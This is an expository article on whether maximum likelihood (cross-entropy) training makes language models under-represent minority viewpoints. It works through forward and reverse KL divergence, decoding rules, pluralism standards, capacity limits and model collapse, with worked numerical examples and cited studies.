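# Maximum likelihood training and the loss of minority viewpoints in language model output

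## How language models learn and produce text, and what it means to lose a viewpoint

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. On questions where people disagree, these chatbots often give the most common answer at a much higher rate than people do, and the views of small minorities become rarer or disappear. Researchers do not agree on the cause. Some blame maximum likelihood training, the method by which language models first learn, in which developers adjust a model so that it gives the training text the highest possible probability. Others blame later stages of training, the training text, or the way studies measure the loss.

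### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut to four candidates for the next token, their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it.

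Training applies the same procedure to text that already exists. At every position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes minus the logarithm of it as a penalty. If the text went on with "all", the penalty is 0.82 (in natural logarithms); if it went on with "that", 2.53. A probability of 1 would cost nothing. Cross-entropy is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

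cross-entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for it given the earlier tokens. The program changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average, takes another batch of text, and repeats. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the model with the lowest cross-entropy also gives the training text the highest probability, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum likelihood training.

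At each position in a text, the training penalty depends only on the token that the writer chose, so a model can learn about disagreement only from many texts in which writers answer similar questions differently. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) splits the training objective into one term per context and shows that contexts count in proportion to how often they occur. A poor fit on a rarely discussed question therefore adds little to the total penalty.

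### From base model to assistant

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. It produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of unrelated web text. A tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

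Two kinds of tuning produce most of that difference. Instruction tuning continues training on example requests paired with good answers, still using cross-entropy on each token as the penalty. Preference tuning starts from pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a rater preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred kind. Unlike instruction tuning, it compares whole replies and teaches the model which ones to avoid. In a common version, a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences and then scores new replies. Many developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

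The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, so researchers can compare one stage with the next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then up to 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and everything after it about nine. The developers deliberately included some instruction examples in the second batch of text, before instruction tuning. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already learned from some assistant-style writing, so comparing it with a tuned model does not completely isolate the effect of such writing.

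### How probabilities become an answer

Suppose many writers each answer a contested question once, such as whether the voting age should fall to 16. Of these writers, 70% answer no (A), 25% answer yes (B), and 5% would abolish the age limit altogether (C). If a model gives these answers the probabilities a, b and c, its average penalty on the choice between them is −(0.70 log a + 0.25 log b + 0.05 log c). Each writer contributes one term to this average, so one term in twenty comes from a writer who answered C.

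Suppose the model has learned the shares exactly. It outputs a list of token probabilities, and a separate rule, called decoding, picks from the list. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. If each answer begins with a different token, greedy decoding always produces A, and both minority views disappear from the output even though the model has learned them. Drawing at random according to the probabilities gives A in 70% of replies, B in 25% and C in 5%. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability, and remarks that if a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, writing it every time over-represents it.

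Developers rarely use either rule unmodified. Jurafsky and Martin explain that greedy text is generic and repetitive, while plain random drawing picks odd tokens often enough to produce strange sentences. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing, using a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens them and often a cut-off. One common cut-off keeps the smallest set of tokens that together reach 90 or 95% of the probability. At 90%, A and B together reach the threshold, so C cannot appear.

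Real answers are more complicated because a viewpoint can be worded in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. For example, the writers who answer A might open in ten different ways, each with a probability of 7%, while everyone who answers B opens with "Yes", which has a probability of 25%. Greedy decoding would then start with "Yes" and go on to write the minority view. A rule that favours likely tokens will often favour the majority view, but not always.

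The same complication affects measurement. Some studies use the probabilities of the first token in a multiple-choice answer, some count the views in a batch of sampled replies, and some ask the model to estimate the percentages itself. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that these three quantities are not interchangeable.

### Three ways to lose a view

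A view may appear less often than its share. If the model's replies split 80/19/1 among views A, B and C, both minority views still appear, but C appears in 1% of replies instead of 5%.

A view may also never appear. Total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two splits are, is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the shares. By this measure, a split of 75/25/0 is only 0.05 from the original 70/25/5. A split of 65/25/10 is equally far away, although it doubles C's share instead of erasing it. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example and recommend that studies report separately what happens to low-frequency answers. It is also hard to tell from a handful of replies whether a view is absent. Even a model that gives C its full 5% will produce no C in 20 independent replies about 36% of the time.

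Models can under-represent a viewpoint without dropping it entirely, as a study of book reviews shows. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, sorted the sentences of human reviews into recurring themes and looked for the same themes in reviews that models wrote. When the prompts gave Google's Gemini 2.5 a different persona for each review, about 98% of the human themes appeared at least once, but rarer themes were still under-represented. When the researchers instead grouped whole reviews by their mix of themes, the same setup covered only about a third of the groups, while a fresh sample of human reviews covered nearly all of them.

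Third, a model can lose the differences between groups of people. If half the writers in the example live in the city and split 90/8/2, and the other half live in the country and split 50/42/8, the overall split is 70/25/5. A model that answers 70/25/5 for both groups matches the overall split exactly but erases the difference between them. A model can even reverse two groups without changing the total, as Wu and Bodhwani show.

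Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found this happening between countries. They had four models fill in two surveys as simulated residents of several countries. By one standard distance measure, detailed personas came closest to the real answers in seven of eight comparisons, but they kept only 14 to 59% of the real divergence between countries. The researchers had drawn the personas' traits without regard to country, which may explain part of the flattening. A prompt that gave only the country produced roughly two to five times the real divergence.

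A model can also lose the differences within a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call it "flattening" when a model asked to speak as a woman, for example, loses the differences among women, such as those between Black and white women. They distinguish this from misportrayal, where the model's answer resembles what outsiders think of a group more than what its members think of themselves. A model could misportray a group even if its answers varied widely.

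### Which minority

"Minority" covers at least three things in this literature, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

A minority viewpoint is one held by a small share of a stated population. The population matters because a view held by 5% of a country may be held by 40% of one of its regions. Opinion surveys measure minority viewpoints in this sense, and C stands for one of them.

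Members of a demographic minority may well hold the majority view. Studies that ask a model to speak as a member of some group measure how well it portrays that group, and the groups it portrays badly are not always small or marginal. Wang and colleagues asked four models what life is like with a given identity, then compared their answers with those of real group members and of outsiders imitating them. When the models spoke as a white person, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons.

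Rare text is the third kind, and the only one that directly affects the training objective, because cross-entropy is calculated over tokens, not people. A view that many people hold can be rare in text if they seldom write, while a few people who write constantly can spread theirs across the web. The example avoids this problem by having each writer answer once. Majer and colleagues searched a web crawl that developers had used to train a model family earlier than Olmo 3. For the books they could match, the crawl contained about 0.8% of the reviews on Goodreads, a book-rating site. About a third of those books had more than 5% of their reviews in the crawl, and about an eighth had less than 0.1%. A view held by one reader in ten could therefore be common in the training text for one book and missing for another.

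### Three standards for a model

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the model should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three standards that most later work has adopted.

- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does, so that C appears in 5% of replies.
- Overton pluralism: the model sets out all the reasonable answers in one reply. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Whether a 5% view qualifies is a matter of judgement.
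- Steerable pluralism: the model speaks faithfully for a chosen group or outlook on request, so that a user who asks for C's case gets the one its holders would make.

A model can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a model that always answers A, but argues well for C when a user asks, is steerable but does badly on the distributional standard. The amount of evidence also varies between standards. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that both aimed at one of these standards and checked the result against real people's views. Some papers covered more than one combination of standard and population, so Wu and Bodhwani counted 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton.

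### The competing explanations

Five accounts of the loss are in play.

- Cross-entropy itself favours likely text, so training pushes a model towards the majority answer.
- Cross-entropy is neutral, but a model of limited size, trained on limited text, estimates rare views worst.
- The base model learns the minority views, and tuning or decoding then removes them from the output.
- The written record is skewed, and the model reproduces it.
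- The loss is smaller than it looks, because part of it comes from the prompt, the measure or the choice of comparison.

The first account differs from the others on a mathematical question, whether the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy in the example give C its 5% or something less. Wang and colleagues hold that the objective rewards the likelier output and so erases variety, while Sorensen and colleagues hold that it encourages a model to learn how a population's speech is distributed. The phrase "mode-seeking bias of maximum likelihood" fits the first view but contradicts standard usage, in which maximum likelihood is mode-covering, meaning that it spreads probability over every peak in the data rather than only the largest.

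Settling the other disagreements requires evidence. If tuning is responsible, a base model should still express C in about 5% of its replies under plain random sampling. If model size and the amount of data are responsible, the shortfall should shrink as both grow. If a skewed record is responsible, C should already be underrepresented in the training text, which researchers can check only where developers publish that text.

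It also matters what kind of variety is lost. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through tuning and found that variety fell most sharply at instruction tuning or at preference tuning, depending on the training data. On some tasks, nearly all the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, and on others, most of it came from correct answers becoming more similar. Contested questions have no answer key, so the two kinds of loss can't be separated this way.

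## Whether cross-entropy rewards the majority answer

Wang and colleagues argue that losses such as cross-entropy "reward models for producing the more likely text outputs". A question such as what it is like to be a woman in America has many acceptable answers, but they say the loss discourages this variety, so differences among women disappear from the output. They expect newer models to have the same fault as long as developers train them on web text with a likelihood loss. They make no claim about other kinds of training, such as pretraining with human feedback or training on text labelled with its author's identity.

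Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) made a similar argument in a preprint, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They called the fault "inherent in the modeling objective itself", because next-token prediction favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. The version later published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) drops that wording. It argues that the training text is skewed and that training amplifies the skew by favouring patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise, and it cites two earlier studies of bias amplification in support. Neither version derives the effect from the formula for cross-entropy.

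Frequent answers influence training more than rare ones, but cross-entropy rewards the majority answer only if a model can lower its penalty by giving that answer more probability than its share of the training data. Whether this is possible follows from the formula.

### The split with the lowest penalty

Take the voting-age example again, with writers split 70/25/5 between A, B and C. Write p for the writers' shares and q for the model's probabilities. The average penalty is

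L(q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

When the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares, this comes to 0.746 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The same number is the entropy of the writers' answers, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how much they disagree. For any other split, the difference between the penalty and the entropy is

L(q) − H(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The right-hand side is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between data and model that averages over the data. It can't be negative. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Putting qᵢ/pᵢ in place of x gives

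Σᵢ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σᵢ qᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ = 0

Reversing the sign shows that the forward KL divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when qᵢ = pᵢ for every answer. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the data, which training can't change, plus the forward KL divergence, so the model with the lowest average penalty gives C a probability of exactly 5%.

Exaggerating the majority raises a model's penalty, to 0.906 nats at 90/9/1. As C's probability approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, but slowly. Once C is rare, each further tenfold cut adds about 0.115 nats. Too much variety also raises the penalty, to 1.099 nats for a model that gives each answer a probability of one third.

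Each training step also moves the model towards the data's shares. A model first computes a score for each candidate and then converts the scores into probabilities. According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), the slope of the penalty with respect to a candidate's score is the model's share minus the data's share. At 90/9/1, the slopes are +0.20 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.04 for C. Training moves each score against its slope, so the next step lowers A and raises both minority answers. From an even split, the step would raise A and lower the other two. Training that starts near an even split therefore moves towards the majority answer, but the loss does not push A past its 70% share of the data.

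Wang and colleagues are right about any single text. If its writer answered A, the training step raises A's score and lowers the scores of B and C, however reasonable those answers are. But across all the texts, these changes cancel when the model's probabilities match the 70/25/5 split. Each text that answers A then raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.30, and each text that answers something else lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.70. The changes cancel because 70% of 0.30 equals 30% of 0.70. For C, a few large increases balance many small decreases.

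Some other objectives would reward the majority answer. If the training program gave one point for each correct guess, always guessing A would score 0.70 points on average, while guessing in proportion to the writers' shares would score only 0.555. The majority answer would also win if the program swapped the roles of p and q in cross-entropy, so that it drew answers from the model and penalised those that were rare among the writers. The average penalty would then be 0.357 for always answering A, less than half the 0.746 for matching the writers' shares. "Producing the more likely text outputs" describes this swapped quantity much better than it describes cross-entropy.

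Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise its expected value only by reporting the true probabilities. Aboulalaâ notes that the logarithmic penalty is, up to rescaling, the only strictly proper one that depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Because only that probability matters, a training program can compute the penalty one token at a time, without knowing how other writers would have continued.

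### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Reverse KL divergence averages over the model's output instead of the data:

reverse KL = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Reverse KL equals the swapped cross-entropy minus the entropy of the model's own answers. Subtracting the entropy rewards varied answers and so removes the advantage of always answering A. Like forward KL, reverse KL is zero at the true shares and positive everywhere else. The two directions differ in how heavily they penalise each kind of error, as the voting-age example shows (figures in nats).

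| Model's split (A/B/C) | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/25/5 | 0.746 | 0 | 0 |
| 80/19/1 | 0.802 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| 90/9/1 | 0.906 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| 74/26/0 | infinite | infinite | 0.051 |
| Equal thirds | 1.099 | 0.353 | 0.481 |

If the model gives answer C zero probability, forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is close to zero, because an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum.

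A model that can match the data exactly will do so under either measure. The choice of measure matters when the model is too simple to match the data, and the usual illustration is a single bell curve fitted to two groups. Suppose people's positions on an issue lie along a line, with 70% clustered around −3 and 30% around +3. Each cluster is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The single curve that minimises forward KL has the same mean and variance as the whole population. The mean is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2. The variance is 1 from within the clusters plus 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 7.56 from the distance between them, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.9. This wide curve peaks at a point where few people stand. The curve that minimises reverse KL sits near −3 with a standard deviation of about 1, and it ignores the minority. (A fitting program that started near +3 could get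 stuck there and drop the majority instead.)

| | Below −2 | From −2 to +2 | Above +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| Curve fitted by forward KL | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Curve fitted by reverse KL | 84% | 16% | 0% |

The wide curve is closer to the population when measured by forward KL, at 0.47 nats compared with 4.79 for the narrow curve. Under reverse KL, the narrow curve is closer, at 0.36 nats compared with 0.95 for the wide curve.

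Because of examples like this, forward KL is called mode-covering and reverse KL is called mode-seeking. Maximum likelihood training minimises forward KL, so the literature calls it mode-covering too. The wide curve covers the minority but doesn't give it its full share, since the minority's side of the line gets 14% of the draws instead of 25%. Nearly half the draws express middling positions that few people hold. The majority is also underrepresented, so the curve fails by blending the two groups, not by replacing the minority's views with the majority's.

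Machine-learning researchers have mostly complained that likelihood training makes models cover too much. In *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) argued against using it for systems meant to produce realistic samples, because a model trained to cover everything in the data also produces things that never occur there. He reasoned that people who judge such a system see only its output, so they notice implausible samples but not missing ones. He considered reverse KL ideal for this purpose, though he acknowledged that it ignores smaller modes completely.

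In *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Li and Malik (2018) replied that the case for reverse KL assumes unlimited samples from the true distribution. With a finite set of examples, reverse KL would prevent the model from producing anything outside that set, while maximum likelihood "disallows mode dropping". They also warned that a model can make its samples look better by dropping the modes it handles badly. Huszár and his critics disagree about which objective developers should use, but they agree that likelihood is the one that keeps small modes.

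*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the same behaviour in language models as hedging. Any word might come next, and the penalty is very large if the model gave that word almost no probability, so a model lowers its expected loss by keeping a little probability on every word. The paper treats a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary.

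### When a language model cannot match every split

Unlike a single bell curve, a language model can represent whatever split of answers the data contain for any one question. Its limits come from using the same parameters for an enormous number of contexts, so a better fit in one may mean a worse fit in another. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) therefore treats the bell-curve example as an imperfect guide to language models and replaces it with a small artificial model. This model has 64 words and, by default, 2,048 contexts, each with its own target distribution, and one shared table of weights produces the scores for all of them. With few contexts, the model reproduced the targets under both forward and reverse KL. With too many, forward KL made its distributions more spread out than the targets. Reverse KL made them more concentrated at first,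 but it also spread them out once the task became hard enough.

For forward KL they also prove an exact result. Multiply all of a model's scores by a common factor, which is what a temperature setting does during decoding. At a minimum of the training penalty, a tiny change in that factor can't lower the penalty, or the model would not be at a minimum. Working this condition through the formula gives

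average entropy of the model = average cross-entropy = average entropy of the data + average forward KL

The averages run over all the contexts in the training data, so a model that fails to match its data must have higher entropy than the data on average, by exactly the amount of the mismatch. If cross-entropy generally pushed models to give likely answers too much probability, their entropy would fall below the data's.

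Zucchet and Linderman tested the equality on several sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and on an older family of open models called Pythia. The equality held closely, although it could have failed because developers usually stop training before it has fully converged. The researchers conclude that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text that the data would not contain, and do not tend to assign too much to likely words.

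This is strong evidence against a general pull towards the majority, but it concerns an average over all contexts. A model could satisfy the equality while being too confident on contested political questions and too uncertain everywhere else. Extra entropy also does not in itself help minority viewpoints, because probability assigned to misplaced words or invented facts adds to the entropy without increasing C's share of the output.

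Sharing parameters can also blur the differences between groups. The earlier city and country writers, equal in number, split 90/8/2 and 50/42/8. If the text gives no clue to where a writer lives, or the model can't use the clue, it has to give the same split for both groups. The average penalty over the two groups equals the penalty against their combined shares, so cross-entropy is lowest at 70/25/5. Reverse KL, averaged over the two groups, would be lowest at about 75/20.5/4.5, which favours the majority view. Under cross-entropy, every view keeps its overall share, and the model loses only the difference between city and country.

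This gives part of Wang and colleagues' argument a sounder basis. They also point out that web text rarely records who wrote it. A model trained on such text has little chance to learn how one group's answers differ from another's, and training with cross-entropy doesn't supply the missing information. But a model that had merged women's answers with those of other groups would still give varied replies when asked repeatedly to speak as a woman, so merging can't explain why the replies in their experiment varied less than those of the people they surveyed.

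### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes unlimited text, a model flexible enough to match every split, and output drawn at random from the model's unmodified probabilities. No real system meets all of these conditions. With limited text, for instance, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the sample, so if nobody in the sample answered C, the best-fitting probability for C is zero.

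Decoding at a temperature below 1 does favour high-probability continuations. A temperature of 0.5 would turn a perfectly learned 70/25/5 split into about 88/11/0.5. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so a lowered temperature can't account for their result. However, all four of their models had been trained further as assistants, and they suggest that this made the two GPT models especially flat. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the pretraining objective from those of later stages.

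Mode-covering may contribute indirectly to the loss of minority views, because an objective that spreads probability too widely can lead developers to use decoding rules that narrow it too much. Aboulalaâ estimates that a typical model gives implausible tokens a few per cent of the probability in total. At 3% per token, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, and a single bad token can spoil the text that follows. Developers therefore use cut-offs to exclude unlikely tokens, but these don't distinguish nonsensical words from uncommon opinions, and they can remove fairly likely words as well. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after the opening "Donald". A rule that keeps the top 95% of the probability then excludes every other next word.

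The size of the penalties also partly supports the original claim. Cross-entropy is lowest when C gets its full 5%, but it rises very little when C gets less. Halving C to 2.5% and scaling up the other two answers to compensate adds 0.010 nats, or just over 1% of the total cross-entropy. Halving B in the same way adds 0.058 nats.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how far this neglect can go. An answer is under-covered if the model gives it at most a chosen fraction of its true probability. For a fraction of one-twentieth, the share of answers that are under-covered is at most the forward KL divergence divided by about 2. A divergence of 0.103 nats therefore allows about 5.2% of answers to be under-covered, and cutting C to a twentieth of its share produces almost exactly that divergence. Ruling out so severe a loss of a 5% view would require a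 divergence below 0.1 nats on this question.

Training doesn't ensure this for a rarely discussed question, because such a question counts for little in the average. If the voting-age question made up one context in a million, cutting C's probability by 95% would raise the overall penalty by about a ten-millionth of a nat. Cross-entropy would still be lowest with C at its full share, but a model with limited data or capacity could reduce its penalty far more by improving its predictions on almost anything else.

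## The view that limited data and model size cost minorities most

The case against likelihood training is much stronger outside the proof's ideal conditions, when text is limited and the model can't fit every context. Because cross-entropy averages over tokens, a group that wrote 1% of the text carries 1% of the weight. If a model's cross-entropy on that group's text is 0.5 nats per token higher than it could be, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. An improvement of 0.006 nats per token on the other 99% would outweigh that. A model with too few parameters to fit everything can therefore reach a lower average by fitting the minority's text less well.

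Suppose the 1% group in the voting-age example splits 20/20/60, so that most of its members would abolish the age limit, while the population as a whole still splits 70/25/5. A model that doesn't learn to recognise the group's writing will predict 70/25/5 for its members too. This raises the loss by about 1.2 nats on each of the group's answers, but by only 0.012 nats averaged over all writers. C still makes up 5% of the overall output, but when the model continues a text by a member of the group, C's probability is 5% instead of 60%.

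*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that rare facts are harder to learn from. Common facts repeatedly push the parameters in a consistent direction, while rare ones change them occasionally and erratically.

### How a falling average can hide a worse tail

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured common and rare words separately. They trained models of 85 million parameters on the same text and varied only the vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The 2,500 most common words made up about three quarters of the text and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total penalty. As the vocabulary grew, the average penalty on these words fell by about 0.1 nats, while the penalty on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats, so the typical probability of the correct rare word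 fell to about a ninth of what it had been. The overall average still improved, from 3.18 to 3.14 nats, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the decline on rare words.

As Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the penalty on common words fell from 4.48 to 3.38 nats, and predictions of rare words did not get worse. Chung and Kim's results confirm that training can improve the average while making predictions of rare items worse, but they give no reason to expect this from larger models.

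### Capacity thresholds

A small model may learn almost nothing from a minor source, however long it trains. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with web text and trained models on 32 billion tokens. A model of 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of the training text, and its accuracy climbed steadily only above 30%. The accuracy of a model of 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero until they made up more than 30% of the text, and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

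Longer training barely helped. With the share fixed at 20%, the researchers extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens. Its accuracy was still near zero after about 3,000 passes over each biography.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack: each unit of the model's capacity goes where it lowers the average penalty most. Storing a fact lowers the penalty in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Web text always offers more to learn, but with diminishing returns. If the avoidable penalty on web text shrinks with model size M as 1/M^α, the gain from one more unit of capacity shrinks as 1/M^(α+1). In a small model, web text remains the better use of every unit, so the biographies get none. In a larger model, the gain from web text eventually drops below the gain from the biographies. Because all the biographies are equally frequent, they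 become worth learning at the same point, which explains the sudden jump. The lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning therefore follows

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

When the researchers varied the frequency of the biographies, they measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 that their theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in the base models of the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in web text.

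The 30% threshold is less alarming for minorities than it sounds, because it depends on how often each separate fact recurs, and the source's total share matters only through its effect on that frequency. At a share of 25%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up less than a millionth of the training text. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set at shares up to 30%, but it reached about 40% accuracy when Gu and colleagues kept only a random 56% of the biographies, because each one then appeared more often.

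A viewpoint is more like one fact repeated many times than like thousands of unrelated facts. A 5% view on a widely discussed question should therefore appear more than often enough for any large model to learn it. A 5% view on a question that few people write about might not, and the model would then have to rely on what it had learned from similar questions.

### Where the missing probability goes

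If a model underestimates the probability of rare text, it must overestimate the probability of other text. In an early experiment, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell tried to find out which text this is (*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, 2022). Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and tested them on 500,000 others.

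The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Some shortfall was certain, because the average gap in log probability on sentences drawn from the language is the forward KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The link with rarity is more informative, although length may explain part of it, because the researchers added up the errors over whole sentences, and long sentences tend to be less probable and to give the model more chances to err. Training on more sentences, up to 30 million, reduced the shortfall at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

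LeBrun and colleagues found no matching excess of probability among common sentences. When they randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times per sentence, the models gave the heavily damaged sentences too much probability. The probability missing from rare sentences had gone to ill-formed text. This counts against a simple pull towards the majority and fits the excess entropy that Zucchet and Linderman later measured in larger models. Rare text still loses probability, but plain random sampling would replace it with garbled sentences. The experiment is limited evidence about opinions, since all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and a sentence can be rare without expressing an unusual view.

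Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made a similar comparison with real text and larger models. The training text of the Pythia models is public, so Izzo could count which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in it and compare these counts with the probabilities from models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The two matched almost perfectly for about a fifth of the contexts, and agreement generally improved with model size and further training. But they still differed greatly for a long tail of contexts.

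The models did worse than expected on contexts that were frequent but had varied continuations, which are the closest equivalent to a contested question. Izzo's measure, total variation distance, doesn't show whether the most common continuation gained or lost probability in these cases. A hard limit on what the models could represent is an unlikely cause. Izzo fitted probabilities directly to the counts, under the restriction that the output layer imposes on a model of 2.8 billion parameters, and got a far closer fit than even the largest model did. But that test covered only the sampled contexts, and a real model must fit all of its training text at once.

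In theory, disagreement is hard to learn because ambiguous contexts take up more of a model's capacity. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each context has k equally likely next tokens. Such a context takes about k times as much capacity as one with a single possible next token, and the model at first learns it k times more slowly. For uneven splits, the paper measures ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, so a 70/25/5 split counts as 2.1 equally likely answers. The voting-age question would therefore need about twice the capacity of a question with one answer.

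Training also adds noise because it uses one actual continuation at a time instead of the full split among continuations. In the analysis by Zucchet and colleagues, this noise scatters the estimates around the true shares and leaves an error even after long training. The estimates err in both directions, so the noise makes a model less accurate on contested questions without systematically favouring the majority.

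### Views that drop out of the sample

A rare view may be missing from the training text by chance. If 1% of people hold a view and 100 randomly chosen people write about the question, the probability that none of them expresses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The best-fitting probability for that view is then zero. The chance that the view is missing falls to 5% with 300 writers and about 0.004% with 1,000, so this kind of loss mainly affects questions that few people have written about.

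Chance can also make a rare view look more common than it is. Among 100 writers, a 1% view is absent in about 37% of cases, appears exactly once in about 37%, and appears more than once in about 26%. Over many such questions, the average share of 1% views would still be 1%, so a model that fitted these samples perfectly would lose many rare views without favouring majorities on average. In practice, a language model generalises from similar contexts and gives some probability to answers it has never seen in a particular one, so its losses are less complete than the calculation implies.

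### Training on model output

These chance losses can become permanent when developers train a model on text from an earlier model. Developers now do this both deliberately and by collecting web pages that contain generated text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting deterioration "model collapse". They distinguish an early stage, in which rare events disappear, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

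The simplest case assumes a model that reproduces its training sample perfectly and generates a new sample to train its successor. Once a view is missing from one sample, it has zero probability in every later round. With 100 texts per round, the chance that a view with a 1% share has disappeared rises from 37% after one round to 53% after two and about 73% after five. If the process continues long enough, only one answer survives. Each answer's chance of surviving equals its original share, so in the voting-age example A would be the one left in 70% of cases, B in 25% and C in 5%. Sampling alone therefore removes variety, but each answer's average share across many repetitions of the whole process stays the same.

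Decoding can systematically push output towards the majority. Suppose each model learns its training shares exactly from unlimited text, but generates the next round's text at a temperature of 0.5. The first round gives the 88/11/0.5 split mentioned earlier, and the second gives about 98.4/1.6/0.003. This sharpening can therefore eliminate a minority view much faster than sampling does, and generating more text would not prevent it.

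Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced. The shift towards likely text may come partly from decoding, because the researchers used beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability continuations. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. They note that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, but they did not track any group's views.

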